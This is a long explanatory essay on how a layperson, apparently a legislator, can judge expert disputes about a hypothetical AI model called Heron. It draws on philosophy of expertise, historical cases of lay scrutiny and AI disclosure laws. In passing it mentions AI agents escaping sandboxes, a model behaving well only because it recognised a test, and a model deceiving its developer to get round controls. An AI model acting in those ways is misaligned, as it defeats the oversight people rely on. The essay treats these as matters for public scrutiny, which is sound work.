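This ratio is 4 for the independent expert and 1 for the copyist. It is also 1 for someone who backs the first expert 80% of the time whether she is right or wrong, so occasional disagreement doesn't prove independence. Most real experts fall in between. A second expert who reads the first one's report and catches some of her errors might agree with 72 of her 80 correct verdicts and 12 of her 20 false alarms. The ratio is then 1.5, and confidence rises to 86%.

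A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose all hundred signatories relied on one evaluation, while two equally reliable researchers ran separate tests and found Heron harmless. The letter makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of danger. The two researchers' results divide those odds by 16, which leaves them at 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of danger.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the greater number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that an opinion that depends on someone else's is always worthless. If a careful engineer chooses to follow one evaluator out of twenty, her choice is some evidence that the evaluator is good. This evidence matters most when the novice knows little about the evaluator. Signatories who endorsed the evaluation because a friend sent them the link would provide hardly any such evidence.

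Few opinions about an unreleased model are independent. The people who know it best work for the same company, see the same test results and probably use the same testing software. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can use their own methods, but if the company's logs are incomplete, they may all miss the same information. Commentators who have only read the system card add even less independent evidence, whether or not they agree with it. The legislator will learn more by asking what each signatory examined than by counting signatories. If one of them got past Heron's filter using their own method, that person deserves more of her attention than fifty who only read about it.

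### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats a credential as another kind of agreement, since the people who award a degree are vouching that its holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. He calls people who rate other experts "meta-experts". A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder understands how models learn, but little evidence that they know how criminals attack hospitals. Experience at a leading developer may be a better credential for judging Heron, but people with that experience often still own shares in the company or left after a quarrel with it.

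A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than about their competence. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows only who sponsored a study therefore has some reason to discount a favourable result from a company. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' researchers distorted anything, since companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look good.

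The head of testing has an obvious interest in Heron's release. The researcher may also have something to gain from the decision, perhaps because they sell security advice or because a charity worried about AI pays their salary. An evaluator working inside the company may want it to renew the agreement. If both sides have something to gain, the legislator has no disinterested side to believe. Goldman was more worried about a bias that a whole field shares, because asking more of its members only repeats the bias. A field might exaggerate if it gets more funding when its subject looks alarming, or if most of its members hope to work for the developers they assess.

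Alvin Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. Most people today couldn't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. If someone keeps getting predictions like that right, a novice who hasn't learned any astronomy can still conclude that the person knows something.

Some predictions about AI can be checked quickly. If the researcher says that outsiders will get past a new safeguard within a month, the legislator only has to wait. Predictions about rare disasters are much harder to score. Suppose the researcher puts the chance of a serious accident at 1% per release, the head of testing puts it at 0.1%, and one of them is right. Ten releases then pass without an accident. The chance of that was about 90% under the researcher's estimate and 99% under the head of testing's. If the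 legislator began by trusting them equally, she should now give the researcher a 48% chance of being right, barely less than the 50% she started with. An accident on the next release would raise that to about 90%, but she would have this evidence only after the harm had occurred.

Track records are also short, since safety frameworks are only a few years old, and companies keep many of the relevant forecasts private. A developer could help by publishing a few checkable predictions with each system card, such as how often its filter will fail in the first three months. Outsiders could then check which of its testers' judgements were correct. Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed", and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends that philosophers give up the problem.

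### Who counts as an expert?

The legislator also has to decide whom to ask. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans wanted to sort people by what they had learned from experience rather than by their certificates. Someone with contributory expertise can do the specialist work itself, such as designing Heron's hacking test. Someone with interactional expertise can discuss that work competently with specialists but can't do it. Collins and Evans had their own profession in mind, since a sociologist who studies physicists has to learn enough physics to talk with them but rarely learns enough to contribute. A good technology reporter often has interactional expertise too.

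People can also judge experts without sharing their knowledge. Collins and Evans first called this ability discrimination, and *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), their book, grouped it with similar abilities as meta-expertise. It involves asking whether a speaker has been unreliable before, contradicts themselves, or says only what suits them. Most people who follow the news know that cold fusion failed, although Martin Fleischmann, who helped found the field, understood it far better than they did and kept believing in it. They know because they heard that scientists had reached a consensus. Nobody can judge Heron this way until specialists reach a consensus on it.

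Under this classification, a teenager who has spent two years getting past chatbots' refusals may have contributory expertise on Heron's filter. Collins and Evans counted sheep farmers with no scientific qualifications as experts on their own land and animals. AIDS activists eventually learned enough of the science to join researchers' discussions. But a Nobel laureate in chemistry who signs a letter about Heron's hacking ability counts as a member of the public on that question. Collins and Evans add that scientists just outside a specialism are often more certain about it than those inside, because the outsiders hear a simplified version of the debate.

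They proposed dividing a public decision into a technical phase and a political phase. Only people with relevant expertise contribute to the technical phase, whether or not they have formal qualifications. In the political phase, anyone with a stake can vote or appoint a representative. For example, investors who bought a sheep farm would gain the owner's right to be heard in the political phase, but the purchase wouldn't give them the knowledge of sheep needed to contribute to the technical phase.

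One reason Collins and Evans gave for restricting the technical phase was a demonstration in July 1984, when Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a fast train into a flask used for carrying spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived in front of television cameras, and viewers could easily conclude that the flasks were safe. Specialists noticed that the board had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon, and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact that might have pierced the flask. If Heron's developer invited reporters to watch hired hackers fail to misuse it, the reporters would be in much the same position as the viewers. Collins and Evans didn't want to leave the analysis to the board's own staff, though. They wanted environmental groups to take part, represented by people who understood the engineering.

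Brian Wynne, the sociologist who had studied the sheep farmers, argued in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans assumed a public controversy is about the factual questions scientists ask, whereas people often disagree about what the question should be. Sheila Jasanoff objected in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) that deciding which expertise is relevant is already political, and that the public takes part to hold experts to account as well as to supply missing knowledge. The testers might spend the technical phase on whether Heron can break into a well-defended network. A hospital manager whose network is badly defended might ask why they hadn't tested it on one like hers.

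Collins and Evans are vulnerable here, because they admit to having very little to say about which fields count as relevant. They do leave room for the public's concerns in the political phase. *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, a later paper (Collins, Weinel and Evans, 2010), recommends asking as many technical questions as is reasonable, and publicising the answers widely, before making a decision that is always political in the end. But if the manager has to wait for the political phase, the testing is over by the time she speaks. It would be better to let anyone propose questions before the tests start, and to leave the answers to people who can run the tests. The manager can then describe her network without having to help measure how quickly Heron gets into it.

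### Anderson's checklist

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Goldman. Her paper *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) sets out criteria that anyone with a high school education and an internet connection should be able to apply.

She first ranks expertise on an eight-step scale that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields and researchers who publish regularly on the subject, to the field's leaders. The weight a speaker deserves rises steeply over the last three steps. She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, misleading statistics and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Next, she checks for what she calls epistemic responsibility, a willingness to answer to others who know the subject. People fail this test if they refuse to share data without good reason, take their claims to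 the press before showing them to experts, or keep repeating a refuted claim without replying to the refutation. Finally, she asks whether trustworthy experts have reached a consensus, as shown by literature reviews, surveys of specialists or reports from scientific academies. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is one.

Anderson tried this on global warming, using little more than Wikipedia and its links. She quickly found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity was a significant cause. She also found a petition with 31,072 signatures opposing that view. *Scientific American* had contacted a random sample of 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate science. Only one was an active researcher in the field, and six said they would no longer sign. A reader can see from this that the petition is weak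 evidence without knowing any climate science.

The Reuters Institute (2026) included Anderson's criteria in a paper for journalists, but some of them fit AI badly. Developers don't normally wait for peer review before they announce a model, and their critics often reply within hours. Strictly applying the rule against going to the press first would disqualify almost everyone in the argument. A developer that withholds data on how to get round its filter may have a good reason, and a layperson can't easily tell whether it does. There is no body of reviews or academy reports on Heron, so Anderson would advise suspending judgement. The legislator can suspend judgement about the facts, but she still has to decide about the hearing.

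*Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens in science* disputes Anderson's view that laypeople can easily make such second-order assessments, and argues that experts should do more to make themselves understood. An AI developer could do this by stating in plain language which results its confidence depends on and what it didn't test.

The rule about ignoring refutations applies to AI better than the others do. If the researcher points out that the practice network had no human defenders, and the company responds that Heron has passed rigorous evaluations, the legislator can see that this doesn't answer the point. If the company says instead that it added defenders in a second round of tests, it has at least given the right kind of answer. Anderson notes that such an answer can still be false, and that the rule applies only once the two sides have engaged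 with each other.

### When knowing more divides people

Teaching the public more science is one possible remedy. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change*, tested the idea behind it, that people worry too little about climate change because they don't understand the evidence. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,540 American adults online. Participants rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, took a short science quiz, solved fourteen mathematical word problems and answered questions about their values.

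People who scored better were very slightly less worried, when they should have been more worried if the idea were right. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

Values made a far larger difference. People who favoured social hierarchy and little collective interference with individuals rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it at 7.4. As the combined score for science and numeracy increased, concern rose slightly in the second group (a correlation of 0.08) and fell in the first (−0.12). The two groups were therefore furthest apart among people with the highest scores. Kahan and colleagues found the same widening gap over nuclear power.

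They suggest that a person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate but may greatly affect their friendships. An oil refinery worker who worries about global warming, for example, may lose friends at work. People who are good with evidence can use that skill to find support for their group's position and explain away evidence against it.

Kahan and colleagues call this interpretation provisional, and the survey doesn't establish it. The correlations are tiny, and even −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern within that group. A survey taken at one time also can't show that teaching someone science would make them more partisan. But this survey does give good reason to doubt that ignorance explains the disagreement.

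An earlier experiment that Anderson describes applies more directly to the legislator. Kahan and two other colleagues showed participants fictional authors with photographs and strong academic credentials. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of egalitarian participants but only 23% of hierarchical ones accepted the author as a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. When the same author called it a low risk, 86% of hierarchical participants did so, compared with 51% of egalitarian ones. So people may look up an expert's credentials, as Goldman and Anderson recommend, but give those credentials weight only when they like the expert's conclusion.

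Whether this happens with AI depends on how much opinions about its dangers come to signal which side someone is on. A legislator should be more careful than most, because her party may already have a position on regulating technology companies. She can ask herself whether she would accept the researcher's qualifications if the researcher had called Heron safe. Consulting specialists with different politics would also help. If a critic and a supporter of regulation both say the filter is weak, shared politics can't explain their agreement.

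### What the legislator can do before Friday

Reading and comparing documents is the most reliable thing a layperson can do alone. She can check whether the company's framework requires a safeguard report, whether the company says it wrote one, and whether a test in last year's framework is missing from this year's. Watchdogs do this too, and one used this method to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules over GPT‑5.3‑Codex. She may want a lawyer if the wording is vague.

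A layperson can also check some numbers. If a company reports how many test attacks a safeguard withstood, she can use a calculator to check whether there were enough to support the claimed failure rate. She can look up who employs each expert, ask which of them examined the model, and note who has avoided a direct question.

She will need a specialist to judge whether the test attacks resembled anything a real criminal would try, whether the testers drew out Heron's full abilities, whether it behaved well only because it had recognised a test, and whether the company blacked out a paragraph for security or to avoid embarrassment. The specialist should have done this kind of work and should not depend on either side for income. If she can't find one in time, she can have each side's expert question the other in front of her. She can also ask the head of testing what result would have made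 him hold Heron back. If he can't name one, the score he reports had little influence on the decision.

On Friday she may still not know who is right about the safeguards. She can reasonably call a hearing on much weaker evidence than she would need to ban the model, because a hearing would do very little harm compared with an attack on a hospital.

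## What has lay scrutiny done in medicine, aviation and other technical fields?

It may take years to find out whether the legislator was right to call her hearing. But for most of the older disputes in farming, genetics, medicine and aviation, we can now say what the experts got wrong, what the outsiders added, and whether the result was better.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto hill pastures in Britain. Officials first said the effects would be negligible, but on 20 June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales. They expected the ban to last three weeks.

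The forecast was reasonable if its assumptions held. Samples of Cumbrian lamb had contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, and the government's limit was 1,000. A lamb excretes about half its caesium every 12 days, so one that took in no more would fall below the limit in about a week. Government scientists assumed that the soil would bind the caesium before new grass could absorb it, as happens in lowland clay. But the Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the sheep kept eating contaminated grass. In July the ban became indefinite. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, counts about 9,000 affected farms with more than four million sheep. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012.

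The farmers' knowledge of sheep let them foresee a problem with one experiment, although they hadn't spotted the mistake about the soil. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) describes how scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots, planning to compare the sheep grazing there with sheep on untreated ground. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised keeping lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, although hill farmers knew there was far too little of it.

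The farmers were less clearly right about where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where the authorities had been secretive about a reactor fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes ruled out Sellafield, since it was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in Sellafield's older material. They later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers had good reason to doubt the official account, although some of their theories, such as one about steam from the cooling towers, were much less well supported.

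The farmers had also watched the measurements being made. One told Wynne that 13 or 14 of his sheep failed a radiation test, and that the official then tested them again and got the number down to three. Wynne concluded that both sides were defending their social identities. *Woolly thinking in the field*, in Times Higher Education, questioned that interpretation. Whether or not Wynne is right about identity, the scientists would have run a better experiment if they had listened to the farmers.

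Over the following years, local officials and independent scientists began to work with the farmers, who helped take measurements and discussed the results. Nisbet credits this cooperation with restoring some trust and keeping the lamb trade going, but it didn't shorten the restrictions. In 1997 scientists discussed alternatives with farmers, conservation bodies and others, who rejected many of them, partly to protect the lamb's reputation. Testing therefore continued until the Food Standards Agency calculated how much radiation people would actually get from eating the meat. The more highly exposed consumers would get at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with the usual reference level of 1. Officials had kept an emergency limit for decades, and years of consultation hadn't led anyone to question it.

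### Cambridge residents and recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. P3 was the second-highest of four levels of physical containment in safety guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had just published. Biologists disagreed about whether an altered microbe could escape and make people ill.

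The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded hearings, then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The historian Robin Scheffler writes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) that the council could do this because cities had broad powers over threats to public health. The council also asked for a review board.

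James Sullivan, manager of the City of Cambridge, explained how he chose the board's members in a letter of August 6, 1976. He rejected a panel of biologists because the dispute was among biologists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time lobbying the rest. Instead he appointed residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. They were laypeople when it came to recombinant DNA, though several knew a lot about health. His letter lists nine members, but the board had eight by the time it reported, according to *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's article in Harvard's student newspaper.

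The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and the reports of their own safety committees. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. The most important was that experiments at that level use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The board took this idea from a University of Michigan study. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, said the weakened strain added "one more caution on the experiment, at not much trouble to the researcher".

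Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this rule was stricter than necessary but praised the board's work. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, also praised the board's work. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that in February the council rejected the mayor's proposal for a complete ban and unanimously adopted the board's recommendations. The council also created a five-member committee to oversee the research.

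The decision to go ahead with the research looks right, because fears about the basic technique faded quickly and the work became central to modern medicine. The extra rules are harder to judge, because nobody can know what would have happened without them. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains that local biotechnology firms stayed, partly because clear rules reassured the banks that lent them money for buildings. The moratorium held up research for about seven months, although Harvard's laboratory wouldn't have been ready in that time anyway.

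The board also missed the risk of deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate ignored this risk and was almost entirely about accidents. Sullivan had asked the board to consider safe laboratory practice, including fires and other accidents, but his list did not include bioterrorism.

### AIDS activists and drug trials

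Cambridge's residents joined a dispute between scientists. AIDS activists in the United States took on a method that most medical researchers regarded as settled.

In the first large trial of AZT, doctors gave 145 patients the drug and 137 a placebo. When they stopped the trial in September 1986, one patient on AZT had died, compared with 19 on the placebo. The result was unusually clear, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT early in 1987. But joining a trial was often the only way for people with a fatal disease to get a new drug, and they might get a placebo instead. Some early trials also barred participants from taking other medicines, including drugs that prevented a common and deadly pneumonia. Researchers wanted patients to be as alike as possible so that nothing else could explain a difference between the groups.

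Activists in groups such as ACT UP knew that many patients wouldn't follow the rules of drug trials. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how patients secretly took other medicines or pooled their pills with other participants to make sure they got some of the real drug. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 10%, but half the placebo group secretly takes it. Deaths in that group fall to 15%, so the measured difference is five percentage points instead of ten. The trial would need roughly four times as many patients to detect the smaller difference equally reliably. A trial with more tolerable rules might therefore produce better evidence, even if the patients were less alike.

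AIDS activists taught themselves virology and statistics, and found allies among statisticians who already preferred trials that resembled ordinary medical practice. By 1990 they had seats on the committees of the government's AIDS trials network. Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients and to let more of them take other medicines. These changes were largely right, because doctors needed to know how a drug worked in the people who would take it. The activists had noticed a fault in the trials that the designers had underestimated.

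AIDS activists' campaign for faster drug approval had more mixed results. In 1992 the FDA adopted rules that let it approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For HIV, the obvious surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The Concorde trial soon showed that a drug could raise CD4 counts without improving survival. The trial compared immediate with delayed AZT in 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. CD4 counts were higher with immediate treatment, but three-year survival was 92%, compared with 94% for delayed treatment.

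Some activists changed their minds about early drug approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former members of ACT UP, urged the FDA not to approve the drug saquinavir early without a large trial. Other activists were furious, and the two sides had much the same argument that activists had once had with the FDA.

### Eteplirsen

The 1992 rules mattered again in 2016, when the FDA had to decide whether to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and most lose the ability to walk and die young. Eteplirsen was meant to help the roughly 13% of patients with suitable mutations make some dystrophin.

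The main study had only 12 boys. After a short placebo comparison, all of them took the drug, and its manufacturer, Sarepta, compared their walking with that of earlier patients who hadn't taken it. On April 25, 2016, dozens of relatives, patients and supporters spoke to an FDA advisory committee. Parents said their sons could still do everyday things that a walking test doesn't measure, such as feeding themselves. The committee voted 7–6 that the company had not shown that the drug produced enough dystrophin to be reasonably likely to help. It also voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the walking results did not show a benefit.

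Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved the drug anyway in September. In a further study of 12 boys, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks, and she thought this was enough under the rules on surrogates. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had reviewed the drug, formally appealed her decision, but the FDA's commissioner let it stand. Woodcock's written reasons concerned dystrophin, so it is hard to tell how far the families' campaign influenced her.

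A family could reasonably want to try the drug, because the disease was fatal, the known side effects were modest, and even a small chance of benefit might be worth taking. That is a value judgement, and parents had at least as much right to speak on it as the reviewers. But parents couldn't tell from their experience whether the drug worked. Duchenne progresses at different speeds in different boys, so a boy who was doing well on the drug might have done equally well without it.

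The approval also affected people who had no part in the campaign. The drug cost around $300,000 a year for a typical patient, and insurers had to decide whether to pay. The FDA ordered a trial to confirm the benefit, with a final report due by May 2021, but none had arrived by then. In 2018 the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing the drug. The American approval was weak as a decision about evidence, though some families may still have been glad to have the choice.

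### The Seattle Times and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the aeroplane's nose down. Boeing analysed the system's safety itself and submitted the analysis to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft in 2017. MCAS contributed to two crashes, one in Indonesia in October 2018 that killed 189 people and one in Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 157.

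*How FAA delegated a pivotal 737 safety analysis to Boeing* (Gates, 2019), published in the Seattle Times a week after the second crash, reported that FAA managers had pressed the agency's engineers to leave safety assessments to Boeing and to approve the results quickly. It also described specific faults in Boeing's analysis. The analysis listed 0.6 degrees as the furthest MCAS could move the tail, but the figure on the finished aircraft was 2.5 degrees. According to the reprint in Gulf Times, the analysis also did not account for MCAS resetting and moving the tail again each time a pilot responded. A fault in a single sensor could trigger these repeated movements.

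Dominic Gates learned of these faults from current and former engineers, who asked him not to name them, rather than by analysing the aircraft himself. He had to persuade the engineers to talk and understand them well enough to see why the numbers mattered. Boeing replied that the FAA had found the plane met all requirements, and that the engineers' comments included "some significant mischaracterizations", BNN Bloomberg reported.

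Later investigations supported the central criticisms. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that Boeing and the FAA hadn't properly assessed MCAS as a complete system. A further newspaper investigation, published in The Bend Bulletin as *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis*, found that some important FAA officials had known little about MCAS. Boeing corrected the faults Gates had described by redesigning the system so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event and can't overpower the pilot. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, and Congress tightened the certification rules the next month.

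It is harder to say how much of this the newspaper caused. The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, four days before the story appeared. Daring Fireball's *Seattle Times* (2019) noted that the newspaper had put its findings to Boeing and the FAA four days before the second crash. The newspaper therefore had a good part of the explanation while the aircraft was still flying, but it published too late to prevent either accident. Its story did help shift the inquiry from the two crashes to how the FAA had certified the plane.

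### The MMR scare

Journalists made a different technical dispute much worse. In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues published a paper in the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, about twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. They suggested a possible link with the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), but wrote that they had not proved one. At a press conference, Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately. British health authorities and most specialists continued to recommend MMR.

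Twelve cases without a comparison group could not show that a vaccine causes autism. Most children had the vaccine at about the age when parents first notice signs of autism, so some would show signs soon after it by chance. In 2002 a study of 537,303 Danish children found no higher risk of autism among those who had received MMR. But many British newspapers and broadcasters kept presenting the question as an even contest between two groups of experts. In a survey for Cardiff University researchers at the height of the coverage, 53% of people assumed that equal coverage meant equal evidence on both sides.

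In the mid-1990s, about 92% of children in England had received the MMR vaccine by their second birthday. By 2003–04 this had fallen to 80%, and it did not return to 92% until 2012–13. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008.

Brian Deer, a reporter without medical training, did more than most specialists to expose Wakefield's paper. In February 2004 he reported in the *Sunday Times* that Wakefield had received money through lawyers who were preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers, and that some of the children in the paper were involved in the case. Ten of the paper's authors soon withdrew its suggestion of a link between the vaccine and autism. The *Lancet* retracted the paper in February 2010, and Britain's medical regulator struck Wakefield off that May. Deer also compared the paper with the children's medical records. In the *BMJ*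 in 2011, he reported that three of the nine children it described as having regressive autism had no autism diagnosis, and that five of the 12 children had shown signs of developmental problems before the vaccine, although the paper called them all previously normal. Wakefield has denied any wrongdoing.

Deer was right, but the paper was not retracted until twelve years after publication. Deer, who discredited the claim, and the journalists who had spread it were all laypeople. Deer checked who had paid for the research and whether it matched the original records, whereas much of the earlier coverage had only set one expert's opinion beside another's.

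### Larger studies of public involvement

A reader could pick cases to support almost any view of lay scrutiny. Thomas Beierle tried to avoid this in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002) by gathering 239 published case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions. The processes ranged from public hearings to advisory committees and formal negotiations. Where a case study gave enough information, coders recorded whether the decision improved on what would otherwise have happened, for instance by costing less or by leaving some parties better off and none worse off. They also recorded whether participants had contributed new information, ideas or analysis, and whether they had adequate access to scientific help.

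In most of the cases with usable evidence, the participants improved the decision. More intensive processes, such as negotiations in which a small group had to reach agreement, did better than hearings. This is some evidence against the fear that involving ordinary people makes technical decisions worse.

The sample may make public involvement look better than it is, because people are more likely to write about a process that went well. Suppose 500 of 1,000 processes improve a decision, and researchers write up 40% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. They would publish 200 successes and 50 failures, so a reader would see an 80% success rate when the true rate was 50%. Negotiations might also look good because agencies use them when the parties are already willing to compromise.

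Beierle's coders also had to judge whether each decision was good, and they relied on what the case studies' authors and the participants had said. People who have spent a year negotiating an agreement may well overrate it. A better test would have specialists judge the decisions without knowing how they were reached, but few of the case studies included anything like that.

The US National Research Council reviewed a broader range of evidence in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), including case comparisons, experiments on how groups work and the experience of people who run participation processes. It concluded that when agencies do participation well, it improves decisions, makes people more likely to accept them as legitimate, and leaves participants better able to deal with later problems. It also warned that a badly run process can make matters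 worse.

The phrase "when done well" could make this conclusion true by definition, if people call a process well run only because it turned out well. The panel partly avoided this problem by naming practices that an agency can adopt in advance: committing to use the results, involving people early, publishing its data and assumptions, separating questions of fact from questions of value, and letting outsiders review the analysis. But most of the evidence that these practices work was correlational, and the panel had very few experiments on real decisions.

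Both studies were mainly about participation that a public body had organised, so they are quite good evidence about something like the Cambridge board, but little evidence about an uninvited reporter such as Gates or Deer.

### What the successful outsiders had, and what AI lacks

The outsiders who improved decisions usually had access to knowledge that the decision-makers lacked or had ignored. The farmers knew how sheep behave, AIDS patients knew which rules other patients would break, and Gates knew engineers who had seen the safety analysis. AI's critics can have this kind of knowledge about systems already in use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight people from a Dutch city's staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups to examine software that helps decide welfare claims. Together they identified hazards that the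 city's public register of algorithms didn't reveal, including the difficulty of contesting a wrongful decision.

Critics of an unreleased model, like Gates, need insiders to talk to them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that in many well-known disasters, people inside the organisation knew about the danger, but business pressure or poor communication kept anyone from acting on it. If that is also true of AI developers, protecting employees who speak up may do more good than teaching the public about machine learning.

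Successful critics could also point to something definite. Anyone can see that 2.5 degrees is more than 0.6, and Deer could compare a published description of a child with the child's records. Critics of AI can make similar comparisons when a company has promised a particular test or report, but not for the amount of risk a company accepts, which no framework that Stelling and colleagues examined fully specifies.

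In these cases, somebody also had the power to act on a good objection. The Cambridge council could stop the experiments, and the FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the United States. But no American agency has to certify an AI model before its release, and even SB 53 lets large developers choose their own thresholds. A critic who finds a serious fault in Heron's tests may have nobody to report it to except the company that ran them.

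The Cambridge board had several months to study the problem while the riskiest experiments were on hold. But AI system cards usually come out with the model, so most outsiders start reading only after the decision to release it. Their objections may still improve the next release, as the inquiries into the 737 MAX improved the rules for later aircraft.

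## What can outsiders find out about a developer's safety work?

Suppose an outsider opens Heron's system card on the day the company releases the model. The company wrote the card and probably chose which outside opinions to include. OpenAI described its practice in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. People who test a model for OpenAI before release need the company's approval to publish their findings. OpenAI and the testers agree on excerpts for it to publish, but OpenAI has the final say over what goes into a system card. Testers can publish freely only if they run their own tests on the released model.

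A favourable sentence from an evaluator may come from a long report expressing concern. The evaluator's own account, if there is one, is a better guide. METR wrote separate summaries of its tests of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both listed under its *Updates*.

Outsiders also learn little from system cards about models that a company hasn't released. Developers have often disclosed escapes by AI agents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters story in Hindustan Times. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness even when unsure whether an incident mattered.

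### What the law makes developers report

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A reader of Heron's report would at least know that something was missing, and a court might be able to read the missing text later.

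Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers must also tell the office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these reports under California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

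The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Suppose Heron escapes its sandbox and copies a hospital's appointment records. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has been hurt. Deceiving the company to get round its controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, and it has some room to decide that the escape doesn't qualify.

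Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same office. The hospital's manager could do so, but she might not know which model had attacked her network and could hardly know whether it had deceived its developer. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review hers. A security researcher who has traced an attack back to a model would probably find this channel more useful than she would.

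New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's law closely and allows redactions on similar grounds, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. Companies that sign the code give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses a systemic risk, including their reasons for releasing it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. The public gets at most summaries, which companies publish only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies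 may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

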